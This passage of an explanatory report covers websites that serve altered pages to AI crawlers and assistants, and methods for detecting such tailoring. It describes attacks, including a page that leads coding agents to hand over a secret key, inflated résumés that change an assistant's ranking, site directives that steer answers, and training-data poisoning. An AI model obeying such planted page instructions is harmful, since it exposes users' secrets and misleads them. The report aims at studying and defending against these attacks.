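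One site belonged to an invented designer in Portland, Oregon. Human visitors saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI clients received a profile that accused her of unethical conduct and listed made-up failures. Atlas and other tools then described her as unreliable and unfit to hire. Neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity detected the discrepancy or verified the source.

They would have found little to verify it with, because the designer does not exist and the web presumably held no other account of her. A real designer with clients and press coverage would be harder to defame this way. An attacker would also need a site that the assistant mistook for hers, since she would be very unlikely to publish such a profile herself.

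The other test is closer to something a person might do. SPLX wrote a job posting, a set of criteria and résumés for five fictional candidates, with each résumé on its own page. For one candidate, the server sent AI clients a version of her résumé with grander job titles and extra claims of leadership. Atlas gave her 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model the résumés that people saw, she scored 26 and came last.

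SPLX supplied the human versions as downloaded files, so the route to the model differed as well as the text. The other four candidates got the same scores both times, which suggests that the route made no difference. A candidate could also inflate a résumé that everyone can read, but if she tailors the page, a recruiter who opens it sees only the modest version, and so do former colleagues who might object.

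SPLX sells AI security products and promotes them at the end of its post. It does not report how many times it ran either test or how often the tools were unaffected. It also says its server recognized Perplexity's browser Comet by name, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's complaint that Comet did not identify itself. The tests show that a simple server rule could change an assistant's answer in late 2025. SPLX made all the pages itself, so the tests do not show how often real sites do this.

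### A page that asks for a key

An assistant that can act for its user can do worse than give a wrong answer. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes a site that recognizes an AI agent and sends it a page with instructions to misuse its access to the user's computer. The agent might send private data to the attacker and then finish the original task, so that the user notices nothing.

Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, tested a small part of this on an internal website he set up with documentation for programmers. People could read it freely, but when the server detected an agent, it requested a secret key from the user's machine as proof of the agent's identity. He visited the site with the coding tool Cursor, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in turn, and reports that the attack succeeded in all cases.

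Zychlinski's "all cases" covers one site, one tool and three models that are now more than a year old. He does not say how many attempts he made. He also did not test the same request on a page that every visitor could see. That would probably have fooled the agents equally well, since they had no way to know what other visitors received. Tailoring the page mainly hides the request from a programmer who checks the address in a browser. Zychlinski also described a scenario in which the agent steals browser data while completing the user's task, but he did not try it.

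Removing the page stops the false answers, but a stolen key remains usable until the user discovers the theft and replaces the key.

Zychlinski proposes splitting an agent into two models. One would read web pages but have few powers, and would pass only structured data to the other, which would plan the work. This could keep instructions in a page from reaching the model with greater access. It would not help with the kettle, because the structured data could contain "no recall" as easily as "recalled."

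### How much the answers change

Chen and colleagues measured how pages from real websites affect models' answers. Their sample contained 331 pages that sites had altered in response to a crawler's name and 38 that sites had refused to serve to the crawler. They gave the pages to six open models from three companies, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model summarized each page in three sentences and answered a question about what the site offered.

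A model from a fourth company, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared the answers. It judged whether a user would come away with materially different information if the assistant had read the crawler's copy instead of the browser's. To allow for page churn, the researchers repeated the comparison with two browser copies of the same page. The effect is the difference between the two rates:

Effect = P(crawler's copy changes the answer) − P(second browser copy changes the answer)

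If the crawler's copy led to a materially different answer in 80% of comparisons and the second browser copy, the control, did so in 15%, the effect would be 65 percentage points. The subtraction matters because the control rate reached 25% in some cases. Random wording cannot explain that rate, because the models always chose the most probable next word. Most of it presumably came from ordinary changes to the pages, and some perhaps from inconsistent judging.

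Refusals had the largest effect, at 83 to 100 points depending on the model, followed by shortened pages at 61 to 78 points and replaced pages at 31 to 60. Replaced pages may have had the smallest effect because they can resemble the originals. For example, a shop that shows crawlers a different selection of kettles still sells kettles, so a short summary of the page might not change much.

The figures for refusals should be read differently from the others because the models in the experiment had to answer from the block page alone. In ordinary use, an assistant could tell its user that it failed to open the page, or look for the information elsewhere. The user would be worse served but would not necessarily believe anything false.

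The judge also assessed whether answers differed, not whether they were wrong. A plainer page served to crawlers can lead to a different but accurate summary. Because the researchers chose pages that already differed, their results show how an altered page affects an answer once an assistant has read it. Few popular sites alter pages for visitors that use an AI crawler's name, so most answers would be unaffected.

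Verdicts from a second judge, Qwen2.5-32B, matched the first judge's on 88% of comparisons and also showed a positive effect for every kind of alteration and every model. Qwen2.5-32B was also one of the six models whose answers were being compared, so it was not a fully independent check. For shortened pages, its verdicts put the effect at 58 to 68 points, close to the first judge's result.

The experiment could have missed changes as small as the kettle shop's. Each model saw only the first 6,000 characters of a page, perhaps 1,000 words. A model might also read a 30-word recall notice on a product page and leave it out of its summary, so removing the notice would not change the summary. The loss would appear only when someone asked about safety. Larger commercial models may write better summaries than the six in the test, but if a sentence is missing from the page, they too would have to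 find it elsewhere.

### Directives that anyone can read

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the steering they had found in public llms.txt files works, using 66 directives from those files. The judge model wrote 118 questions, covering 59 sites, that an ordinary user might ask and whose answers the directive should affect. The six models answered them from the site's homepage and the llms.txt text around the directive, with the directive either left in or removed.

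The researchers ran the test with two system prompts, the standing instructions that an assistant's operator gives the model. One was plain, and the other marked retrieved content as untrusted data. The judge decided whether each answer followed the directive, without knowing which version the model had read.

| System prompt | Followed when removed | Followed when kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
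| Plain | 50.0% | 56.9% | 6.9 points |
| Marks retrieved text as untrusted | 46.8% | 53.5% | 6.7 points |

Half of the answers matched the directive even when the models had not seen it. A homepage usually promotes what the company wants promoted, so a faithful description of the site will often match the directive anyway. The directive changed about one answer in fourteen, on questions written so that it could affect the answer.

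The warning about untrusted text barely reduced this effect. The 95% intervals are wide, at 3.2 to 11.0 points for the plain prompt and 2.8 to 11.2 for the warning, so the warning could have helped somewhat without the test detecting it. The results for single models are even less certain, since the 4.2-point difference that three of the six models showed under the plain prompt amounts to five answers.

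Such a warning may work better against instructions that have nothing to do with the user's question. A model can recognize an order to print random numbers as out of place, but a sentence about which of a shop's kettles suits a small kitchen looks like the information the user wanted, and the model can repeat it even while treating it as data. Chen and colleagues recommend that assistants tell users about any instructions a site has given the assistant, instead of relying on the model to ignore them.

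These files are public, so a user or researcher can read the directives. If the kettle shop put the same sentence in a page that only ChatGPT-User receives, the model would probably respond much the same way.

### False phone numbers in open view

Scammers can also mislead assistants without recognizing crawlers. In September 2026, three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a campaign that spreads false customer-service contacts for airlines, travel sites and banks. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), which links to the original report on Vigilance's website, calls the campaign Dark Sourcery.

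The scammers post the contacts in reviews, PDF files and fake support pages, written so that search engines and AI systems will pick them up. Thousands of new posts appear each day on social networks and on government and university websites, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Some phone numbers contain emojis or unusual characters that help them get past filters. A person who asks ChatGPT or Gemini how to change a flight may get the number of a call center that charges far more than the airline or asks for card details.

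The researchers' detection system found attacks in which scammers used the names of 374 companies. Neither account of the report covers how often an assistant gave out a false phone number or how many people called one.

The campaign relies on many posts because anyone can read them and website owners can delete them. Repeating the same number across many posts also makes it look independently confirmed, which one shop with a tailored page cannot do. Lasker told Globes that people trust a number more when several sources appear to support it.

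Deleting a post may not end its effect. Globes reports that cached copies, including some in web archives, still supply AI systems with the false numbers. Correcting a page therefore helps only once the assistant stops using the old copy.

Google told the researchers that its program for reporting security flaws did not cover misleading AI output. OpenAI closed their report because the results were not reproducible, since a model's answers vary. The researchers could at least show OpenAI the posts, but someone misled by a tailored page could not show the text the assistant had read.

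A political campaign reported in October took a similar approach. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, describes research by the Israeli security firm VisionHeight on fake local news sites in at least 14 US states. The sites repeat, with small variations, that a certain candidate is the better choice on housing, taxes or some other issue. Their text seems to be meant for crawlers, though people can read it too, and the sites' settings allow crawlers from the major US AI companies.

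VisionHeight confirmed that Perplexity had cited one of these pages as its first source for an answer. Local races may be especially vulnerable, because few other pages compare the housing positions of two candidates for a minor office. One citation does not show that the campaign changed any votes, and VisionHeight has not identified who runs the campaign.

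## Whether comparison with independent crawls could expose tailored pages

A customer who bought a kettle on an assistant's false advice cannot show anyone the page the assistant read, but a second copy of the page could provide evidence. If the shop hid a recall notice from GPTBot, someone who requested the page at about the same time, and whom the shop took for a customer, would have a copy that includes the notice. Comparing that copy with GPTBot's would reveal the omission. Researchers have used this method to catch search-engine cloaking for about twenty years.

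### Comparing copies to catch search cloaking

In *Cloak and Dagger* (2011), Wang, Savage and Voelker credit Baoning Wu and Brian Davison with what became the standard technique of requesting a page several times, sometimes as a crawler and sometimes as a browser, and comparing the results. Chen and colleagues note that the earliest detectors already allowed for pages changing between requests by also measuring how much two copies sent to the same crawler differed.

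Even when two copies of a page differ by more than churn would explain, the cause may be harmless. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (Wu and Davison, 2006) therefore describes a method with two steps. A filter compares the copies and lists candidates, and a classifier then picks out the pages whose differences seem meant to deceive search engines.

Wang and colleagues built a system called Dagger and ran it on more than 47 million search results. Dagger visited each page as a user who had clicked on a search result, then as Googlebot. It dropped pages whose two copies differed in text by 10% or less, which removed nearly 90% of the pages. It then checked whether the user's copy contained the snippet, the excerpt that a search engine shows under each result. Finally, it compared the structure of the HTML, because a blog's text may change daily without its layout changing. The researchers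 checked samples of the flagged results by hand and found that 29 of 317 from Google (9.1%) and 9 of 75 from Yahoo (12%) were benign, meaning that the sites did send crawlers something different, but not to run a scam.

*Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) extended the comparison to 11 combinations of browser, network and behavior, ranging from a simple Googlebot request sent from Google's own network to a phone on a mobile network. The system visited each page three times with each combination, so it could compare how much the page differed between two kinds of visitor with how much it differed between repeat visits by the same kind. It compared text, HTML, screenshots, images, redirects and topics, and a classifier learned which differences indicated cloaking.

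The researchers tested the system on 75,079 popular pages and 19,867 counterfeit-goods storefronts that earlier researchers had identified as cloaked. It detected 82% of the storefronts and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the popular pages, for an overall accuracy of 95.5%. Many errors came from pages that changed between visits or failed to load. A few apparent errors were correct detections, because some popular sites carried cloaked advertisements, apparently without their operators' knowledge.

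### The copy that outsiders lack

Dagger imitated Googlebot from ordinary addresses, so a site that checked addresses could tell it was an impostor. To find out how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues revisited about 20,000 cloaked pages through Google Translate, which fetched them from Google's addresses. More than half of the pages depended on an address check, but Dagger had still caught all of them.

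Comparing crawls could expose pages tailored for search scams because the scammer has to show the scam to users. When a crawler posed as Googlebot, the page it received did not match the user's copy, which contained the scam.

The kettle shop reverses search cloaking by showing its customers the honest page and GPTBot the deceptive one. If the shop checks IP addresses, an outsider who imitates GPTBot also gets the honest page and finds no difference. The detection rates from search cloaking therefore don't apply to outsiders studying AI crawlers. To expose the shop, someone needs the copy that the real GPTBot received.

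Wang and colleagues used search snippets to see part of what sites had served to the real crawler. AI companies publish nothing similar for their training crawlers, but Common Crawl publishes everything that CCBot receives when it crawls from its verified addresses. A researcher could open recently archived pages in a browser and compare the two versions to find sites that treat CCBot differently. Many pages would have changed before the monthly archive came out, so the researcher would need several browser copies of each page to estimate how much it ordinarily changes. The comparison could expose pages tailored to CCBot, or to crawlers in general, but not a page that a site serves only to GPTBot.

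### What makes a second copy independent

A second copy is independent if the site would have sent the same page to a person. Having another organization collect the copy is not enough, because the collector also has to visit at nearly the same time, from a similar place, and in the way people normally arrive.

The page a site serves can depend on how the visitor arrives. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes spammers who served clean pages to anyone who opened an address directly, as investigators often did. The intended victims clicked through from search results instead. An investigator who opened the address directly would have received the clean page even with an ordinary browser.

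Sites can also buy software that helps them recognize investigators. Invernizzi and colleagues bought ten cloaking programs on the black market for between $167 and $13,188. Three of them used a list of 54,166 crawler IP addresses, which cost $350 a year and was updated twice a day. Another program had a list covering more than 51 million addresses, including those of security companies, hosting providers and universities such as MIT. A researcher on a listed campus would have received the clean page no matter which browser they used.

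Two of the programs also treated any visitor who returned within 24 hours as a crawler. If a method measures churn by requesting a page repeatedly, the second request could therefore get a different page just because it was a repeat visit. Using a new address for each request would avoid this.

A small investigation may still go unnoticed. Invernizzi and colleagues visited sites that used the $350 list, but their own addresses never appeared on it. They suggest that they may have crawled too little to attract attention, or that the list's detection was poor.

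If a second, independently collected copy of a page differs from the training crawler's copy by more than ordinary changes to the page can explain, the site probably treated the two visitors differently, whoever collected the second copy. Matching copies are evidence of the site's honesty only if the site took the second visitor for a person.

### Archives as second copies

Comparison with Common Crawl could miss tailored pages, even though its free archive of billions of pages makes it seem the obvious source of second copies. Sites can recognize its crawler, CCBot, by its name and by the addresses Common Crawl publishes. The archive supplies many pretraining corpora, so a site that wants to mislead AI models has good reason to send CCBot the same false page it sends GPTBot, and the two copies would then match.

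The archive also tends to lack copies from sites that refuse other AI crawlers, because many of those sites refuse CCBot too. Common Crawl reports that participants at a workshop on AI controls discussed the recent popularity of "robot defenses," which some sites use instead of robots.txt. These defenses can block CCBot even where robots.txt allows it. TIME's server sent nothing when Lane's test used CCBot's name, so a missing copy could hide tailoring there.

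Even where the archive has a page, CCBot may have crawled it weeks before or after GPTBot did. If the shop posted the recall notice on the 10th, an accurate copy from the 3rd would lack it. The archive's copy can also be false, since Zhang and colleagues found pages there that anti-AI tools had generated.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, may offer better copies for comparison in one respect. Its Wayback Machine has saved web pages since 1996, mainly for people to read, and journalists, lawyers and courts use it. A site that wants its public record to look honest therefore has a reason to send the Archive its ordinary page. If the site sent GPTBot a tailored page, the two copies would differ.

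Publishers have begun to treat the Internet Archive as a back door for AI companies. According to Lozo (2026), 241 sites deny its crawler access, including the *New York Times* and *USA Today*. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* instead describes these as news sites in nine countries that disallow at least one of the Archive's four named crawlers. A large share belong to USA Today Co. The *New York Times* went further in late 2025 with what Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, called a "hard block". According to a later Nieman Lab article listed on the Internet Archive's help page, more than 340 local news outlets limited the Archive's access.

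The Archive says publishers are blocking it out of fear, and cites a journalist who found that none of them could name an AI company that had taken their articles through it. Whether or not the fear is justified, the blocks remove second copies of pages from many reputable news sites. The Archive also limits how fast visitors can request pages and watches for scraping. An AI company could look up a few disputed pages there, but it probably couldn't look up a billion.

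### Ten million false alarms

Suppose an AI company somehow gets a good independent copy of every page in a crawl of one billion, and 10,000 of those pages are tailored. Its software finds 97% of tailored pages, as PARALLAX did with planted alterations, and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

True flags = 10,000 × 0.97 = 9,700

False flags = 999,990,000 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000,000

Only about one in a thousand of the pages the software flags would be tailored. The software rarely misjudges a page, but untailored pages outnumber tailored ones by about 100,000 to one.

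This example is somewhat unfair to PARALLAX, whose 1% limit applies to sites, not pages. In the main test, the extra Chrome request flagged 41 pages out of fewer than 20,000. That suggests a false-alarm rate of perhaps 0.2% or 0.3% per page, which would still produce two or three million false flags in a billion pages.

Older detectors looked better partly because people used them where cloaking was common. About a fifth of the pages in Invernizzi and colleagues' labeled set were cloaked, so at the error rates they measured, about 96% of the flags on that set would be correct. Wang and colleagues found that 61% of Google's results for "viagra 50mg canada" were cloaked. On the whole web, where cloaking is rarer, most of the pages the same detectors flagged would be honest.

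Repeating the comparison a few days later removes many false alarms, because churn seldom produces the same difference twice. When Chen and colleagues fetched the flagged pages again after four to five days, 90% of the alterations for AI names recurred, but only 5 of the 41 false flags did. The company could also limit its checks to influential pages, such as those about product safety or medicine that its assistant often cites. The table assumes one million such pages, including 1,000 of the 10,000 tailored pages.

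| Pages checked | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion, once | 9,700 | 10,000,000 | 0.1% |
| One billion, with flagged pages checked again | 8,730 | 1,220,000 | 0.7% |
| One million influential pages, once | 970 | 9,990 | 9% |
| One million influential pages, with flagged pages checked again | 873 | 1,220 | 42% |

The last row leaves about 2,100 pages, which one person could review in about a month at five minutes each. But the company would have left 9,000 tailored pages unchecked. The improvement also depends on tailored pages being concentrated among influential ones. If they were spread evenly, the million pages would include only ten of them, and the share of correct flags would be no higher than for the full billion. The effect of the second check is uncertain too, because the estimate rests on only 41 false flags, and the true share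 that recurs could be from about 5% to 26%.

Harmless tailoring makes the task harder. The calculation counts every tailored page as worth finding, but many sites send crawlers a ready-made version of a page that contains the same facts. If 1% of the billion pages differed for such reasons, the software could flag nearly 10 million more pages. A second check would not remove them, because the differences are real and would usually recur. A reviewer could approve a site's ready-made format once and then ignore it, but the kettle shop could leave the recall notice out of a page that otherwise matched the approved format.

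### Hashes and similarity scores

The strictest way to compare two files is with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single pixel or letter produces a different code, and it is not practical to construct another file with the same code. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image with any list of image addresses meant for training. People who download the images can then discard any whose hash does not match, which stops split-view poisoning.

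Requiring exact matches would reject many harmless files, because files also change for ordinary reasons. Carlini and colleagues had a dataset's original images, downloaded in 2018, and requested the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Websites often resize or recompress images, and either changes the hash. A downloader who insisted on exact matches would have thrown away 62% of the surviving images to exclude whatever few were poisoned.

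Hashes also protect only people who check them. Two of the ten datasets in the study already included hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Carlini and colleagues added a verification option to img2dataset, the tool used for most of the downloads they had logged.

Exact hashes work even less well for web pages than for images, because a new timestamp is enough to break the match. They also cannot show that the first copy was genuine. If the site had already tailored the page for the first collector, a hash would help preserve the false version.

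Similarity measures tolerate small changes. Invernizzi and colleagues used one called simhash, which reduces each page to a 64-bit code, and similar pages usually get codes that differ in only a few bits. The codes for a billion pages would fit in 8 gigabytes, so two organizations could compare their crawls without exchanging the pages. But leaving 30 words about a recall out of a 1,000-word page might change the code no more than a new advertisement would. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker could also exploit this kind of tolerance by modifying a poisoned image until its perceptual hash, which ignores small visual changes, matches the original's.

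For this reason, a useful check has to identify which sentences differ as well as count them. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI search services also fetch pages as a browser and flag any text found only in the copy sent to their crawler. This would catch the kettle shop's invented safety rating but not the missing recall notice. To catch the missing notice, the service would have to look for text that only the browser received. That would probably produce more false alarms, since browsers receive cookie notices and product recommendations that crawlers often don't.

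### Agreement across sites

An AI company could instead compare what different sites say. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody has a trusted original against which to check the pages in an archive like Common Crawl. They suggest that model builders could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites to place one false example.

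The same rule could filter out the invented safety rating, which appears only on the shop's pages. But it would also discard true statements that appear in only one place, which might include a small manufacturer's recall notice. The rule also assumes that sites make their claims independently. A company that counted repetitions would have put more trust in the false customer-service numbers that scammers posted widely.

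### Public logs and several locations

Carlini and colleagues also propose public logs modeled on certificate transparency, a system that protects encrypted connections. A browser connecting to a bank relies on an organization called a certificate authority to vouch that an encryption key belongs to the bank's domain. Authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs designed so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. If a bank finds a certificate in the logs that it never requested, it knows that something is wrong.

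In the proposed version for training data, the publisher of an image dataset would log every address, caption and hash. Users could confirm that they all had the same list, so an attacker who took over the publisher could not send one victim a different list unnoticed. Organizations that distribute whole archives could log the archives' contents in the same way.

A log of crawled pages would be less useful. If OpenAI logged the time and hash of every page GPTBot received, it could produce its copy of the kettle page in a dispute and prove that it hadn't edited the copy since logging it. The log wouldn't prove that the shop sent the page, which would require the shop's signature, or show what customers saw. A second collector would have to log its own copy, and routine changes to the page would usually make the two hashes differ even if the shop was honest. The log would also show competitors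 and copyright lawyers exactly which pages OpenAI had collected.

Certificate authorities do something similar to comparing crawls. Before issuing a certificate, an authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by asking them to place a particular code on the website. Someone who diverts internet traffic near the authority could fake the response, so authorities repeat the check from several network locations and look for agreement.

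Checking from several locations works well for certificates because the authority is looking for one exact code, which does not change, and because an attacker on the network usually cannot intercept traffic from every location. The kettle shop, however, receives every request directly, so if all the locations are in data centers it recognizes, it can send them all the same false page. Adding locations helps only if some of them look like customers' homes, and it also introduces legitimate differences between pages, such as local prices and languages.

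### Small unannounced checks

A company does not need a second copy of every page to discourage tailoring. It can do nearly all its crawling under its own name, and check a small sample without announcing the visits:

1. GPTBot requests a page under its own name from its published address and stores the response.
2. Within a minute or two, a checker opens the same page twice in an ordinary browser, from two home or mobile connections.
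3. Software looks for text missing from either side and allows for the difference between the two browser copies.
4. If the software flags the page, the company repeats the comparison a few days later.
5. A person reads the pages that it flags again.

Because GPTBot doesn't run scripts, the company should compare the HTML that each visitor received before any script ran.

The number of pages to check depends on how much of a site is tailored. If a share f of a large site's pages is tailored, a randomly chosen page is honest with probability 1 − f, and k such pages are all honest with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. The chance of picking at least one tailored page is therefore:

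P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the pages are tailored, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. When the tailored share f is small, the required number is about 3 divided by f. If the check detects only a share r of the tailored pages it examines, f in the formula becomes r × f. The last column of the table uses PARALLAX's 42% detection rate for short omissions.

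| Share of pages tailored | Pages for a 95% chance, with perfect detection | Pages for a 95% chance, with 42% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 142 |
| 1% | 299 | 712 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7,132 |

A company that checks five random pages a month on a site would cover 60 in a year, so it can catch widespread tailoring while making very few requests. But it should not punish a site for a flag alone. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per page, a site that tailored no pages would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag in 59 pages. Checking flagged pages again would reduce this to about 7%.

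Random checks are poor at finding a single altered page. If the kettle shop alters one of its 1,000 product pages, the company would have to check 950 of them for a 95% chance of including the altered one. It would do better to check the pages where an alteration would matter most, such as those that mention recalls or those that its assistant has just used to answer a question about safety.

The company could also apply the formula to its whole crawl. If it checked 300,000 random pages with perfect detection and found no tailored ones, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one page in 100,000 was tailored. With weaker detection, it would need to check more pages for the same confidence. The check would give it some evidence of how sites treat verified crawlers, which outside surveys cannot measure.

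A small number of checks is also easier to hide than a large anonymous crawl, as tests by Invernizzi and colleagues suggest. Their system still performed acceptably without the phone on a mobile network, and its false-alarm rate stayed fairly low even when all its browsers used Google's and cloud addresses. That result is ten years old, and a site that pays for current bot detection may recognize such addresses more easily, so home connections are a safer choice for catching a site that deceives crawlers deliberately.

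### Consent and who should do the checking

An unannounced check is still a visit by a machine that poses as a person, but the objection to anonymous crawling is weaker here because the checker asks only for pages that the site has already given to the declared crawler. The company could promise to use the second copy only for comparison and then delete it. It could also say on its crawler page that it makes unannounced checks, without saying when, so that an owner who objects can refuse the declared crawler.

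Chen and colleagues followed rules that a company could adopt. They sent each site at most one request every two seconds, did not log in or solve challenges, and never used an address belonging to an AI company. They also planned to notify affected sites at least 90 days before releasing their data. They did not label their requests as research, because a label would have changed how sites responded.

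The proposed American laws on stealth crawlers could prohibit using an undeclared crawler to check for tailored pages. The federal bill requires disclosure before access, and a general notice on a company's website might not satisfy that requirement. A legislature that wants honest crawling could exempt low-volume checks of pages that a site has already served to a declared crawler.

AI companies could run the checks most easily, since they hold the copies their crawlers received. But a company that finds false pages in its training data may prefer to keep that private, and its competitors would then learn nothing from the check. An independent auditor could run the checks for several companies if each sent it a random sample of new copies, and it might then notice a page that a site served to only one of them. The companies would have to send the copies within minutes, before routine page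 changes obscured the comparison, and they would need to be sure that sharing them was lawful.

A CDN could compare pages without sending any requests, because it already handles the responses to both GPTBot and the site's customers. No other organization has such direct evidence. But the CDN works for the site, and in some cases, such as Cloudflare's decoys, it creates the different content itself. Customers might also object to a CDN keeping copies of the pages they read.

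Invernizzi and colleagues propose that users' browsers supply the second copy. In one version, a search engine attaches a short digest of its crawler's copy to each link in the results. When a user clicks a link, the browser compares the page with the digest and warns her if they differ greatly. An AI assistant could do the same with the sources it cites. The user's copy is about as independent as a copy can be, because the page was supposedly written for her, but a small omission could still be mistaken for a routine update.

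In the other version, browsers anonymously report page digests to the search engine, which fetches the page again if they don't match its copy. This reduces false warnings about pages that have recently changed. Someone could send false reports to get a competitor removed, so Invernizzi and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of reports and following the majority. That works for popular pages but not for rarely visited ones. The reports must also leave out personal content that a site shows to logged-in users. Neither version helps when an answer comes from the model's training and has no link to click.

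### Falsehood shown to everyone

All these comparisons depend on the site serving different versions of the page to different visitors. If the kettle shop printed its invented safety rating on the page that customers read, GPTBot, CCBot and every unannounced checker would receive the same false sentence, and their copies would match. The same is true of the false comments that Graf and colleagues studied.

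Effective checks might therefore lead some dishonest sites to move their lies to the public page. This would still help on pages that people read, because a customer, competitor or regulator could see the safety rating and dispute it. It would help less on a page that hardly anyone visits, such as an old blog post with a new false comment, or one of thousands of pages generated for crawlers to find.

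Curation filters are not designed to catch these pages either. When Zhang and colleagues added a period to the end of each paragraph of a tarpit's output, the share that survived curation rose from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the text made no more sense. Finding a false claim that every visitor receives requires checking it against other evidence, which may not exist for an obscure kettle.
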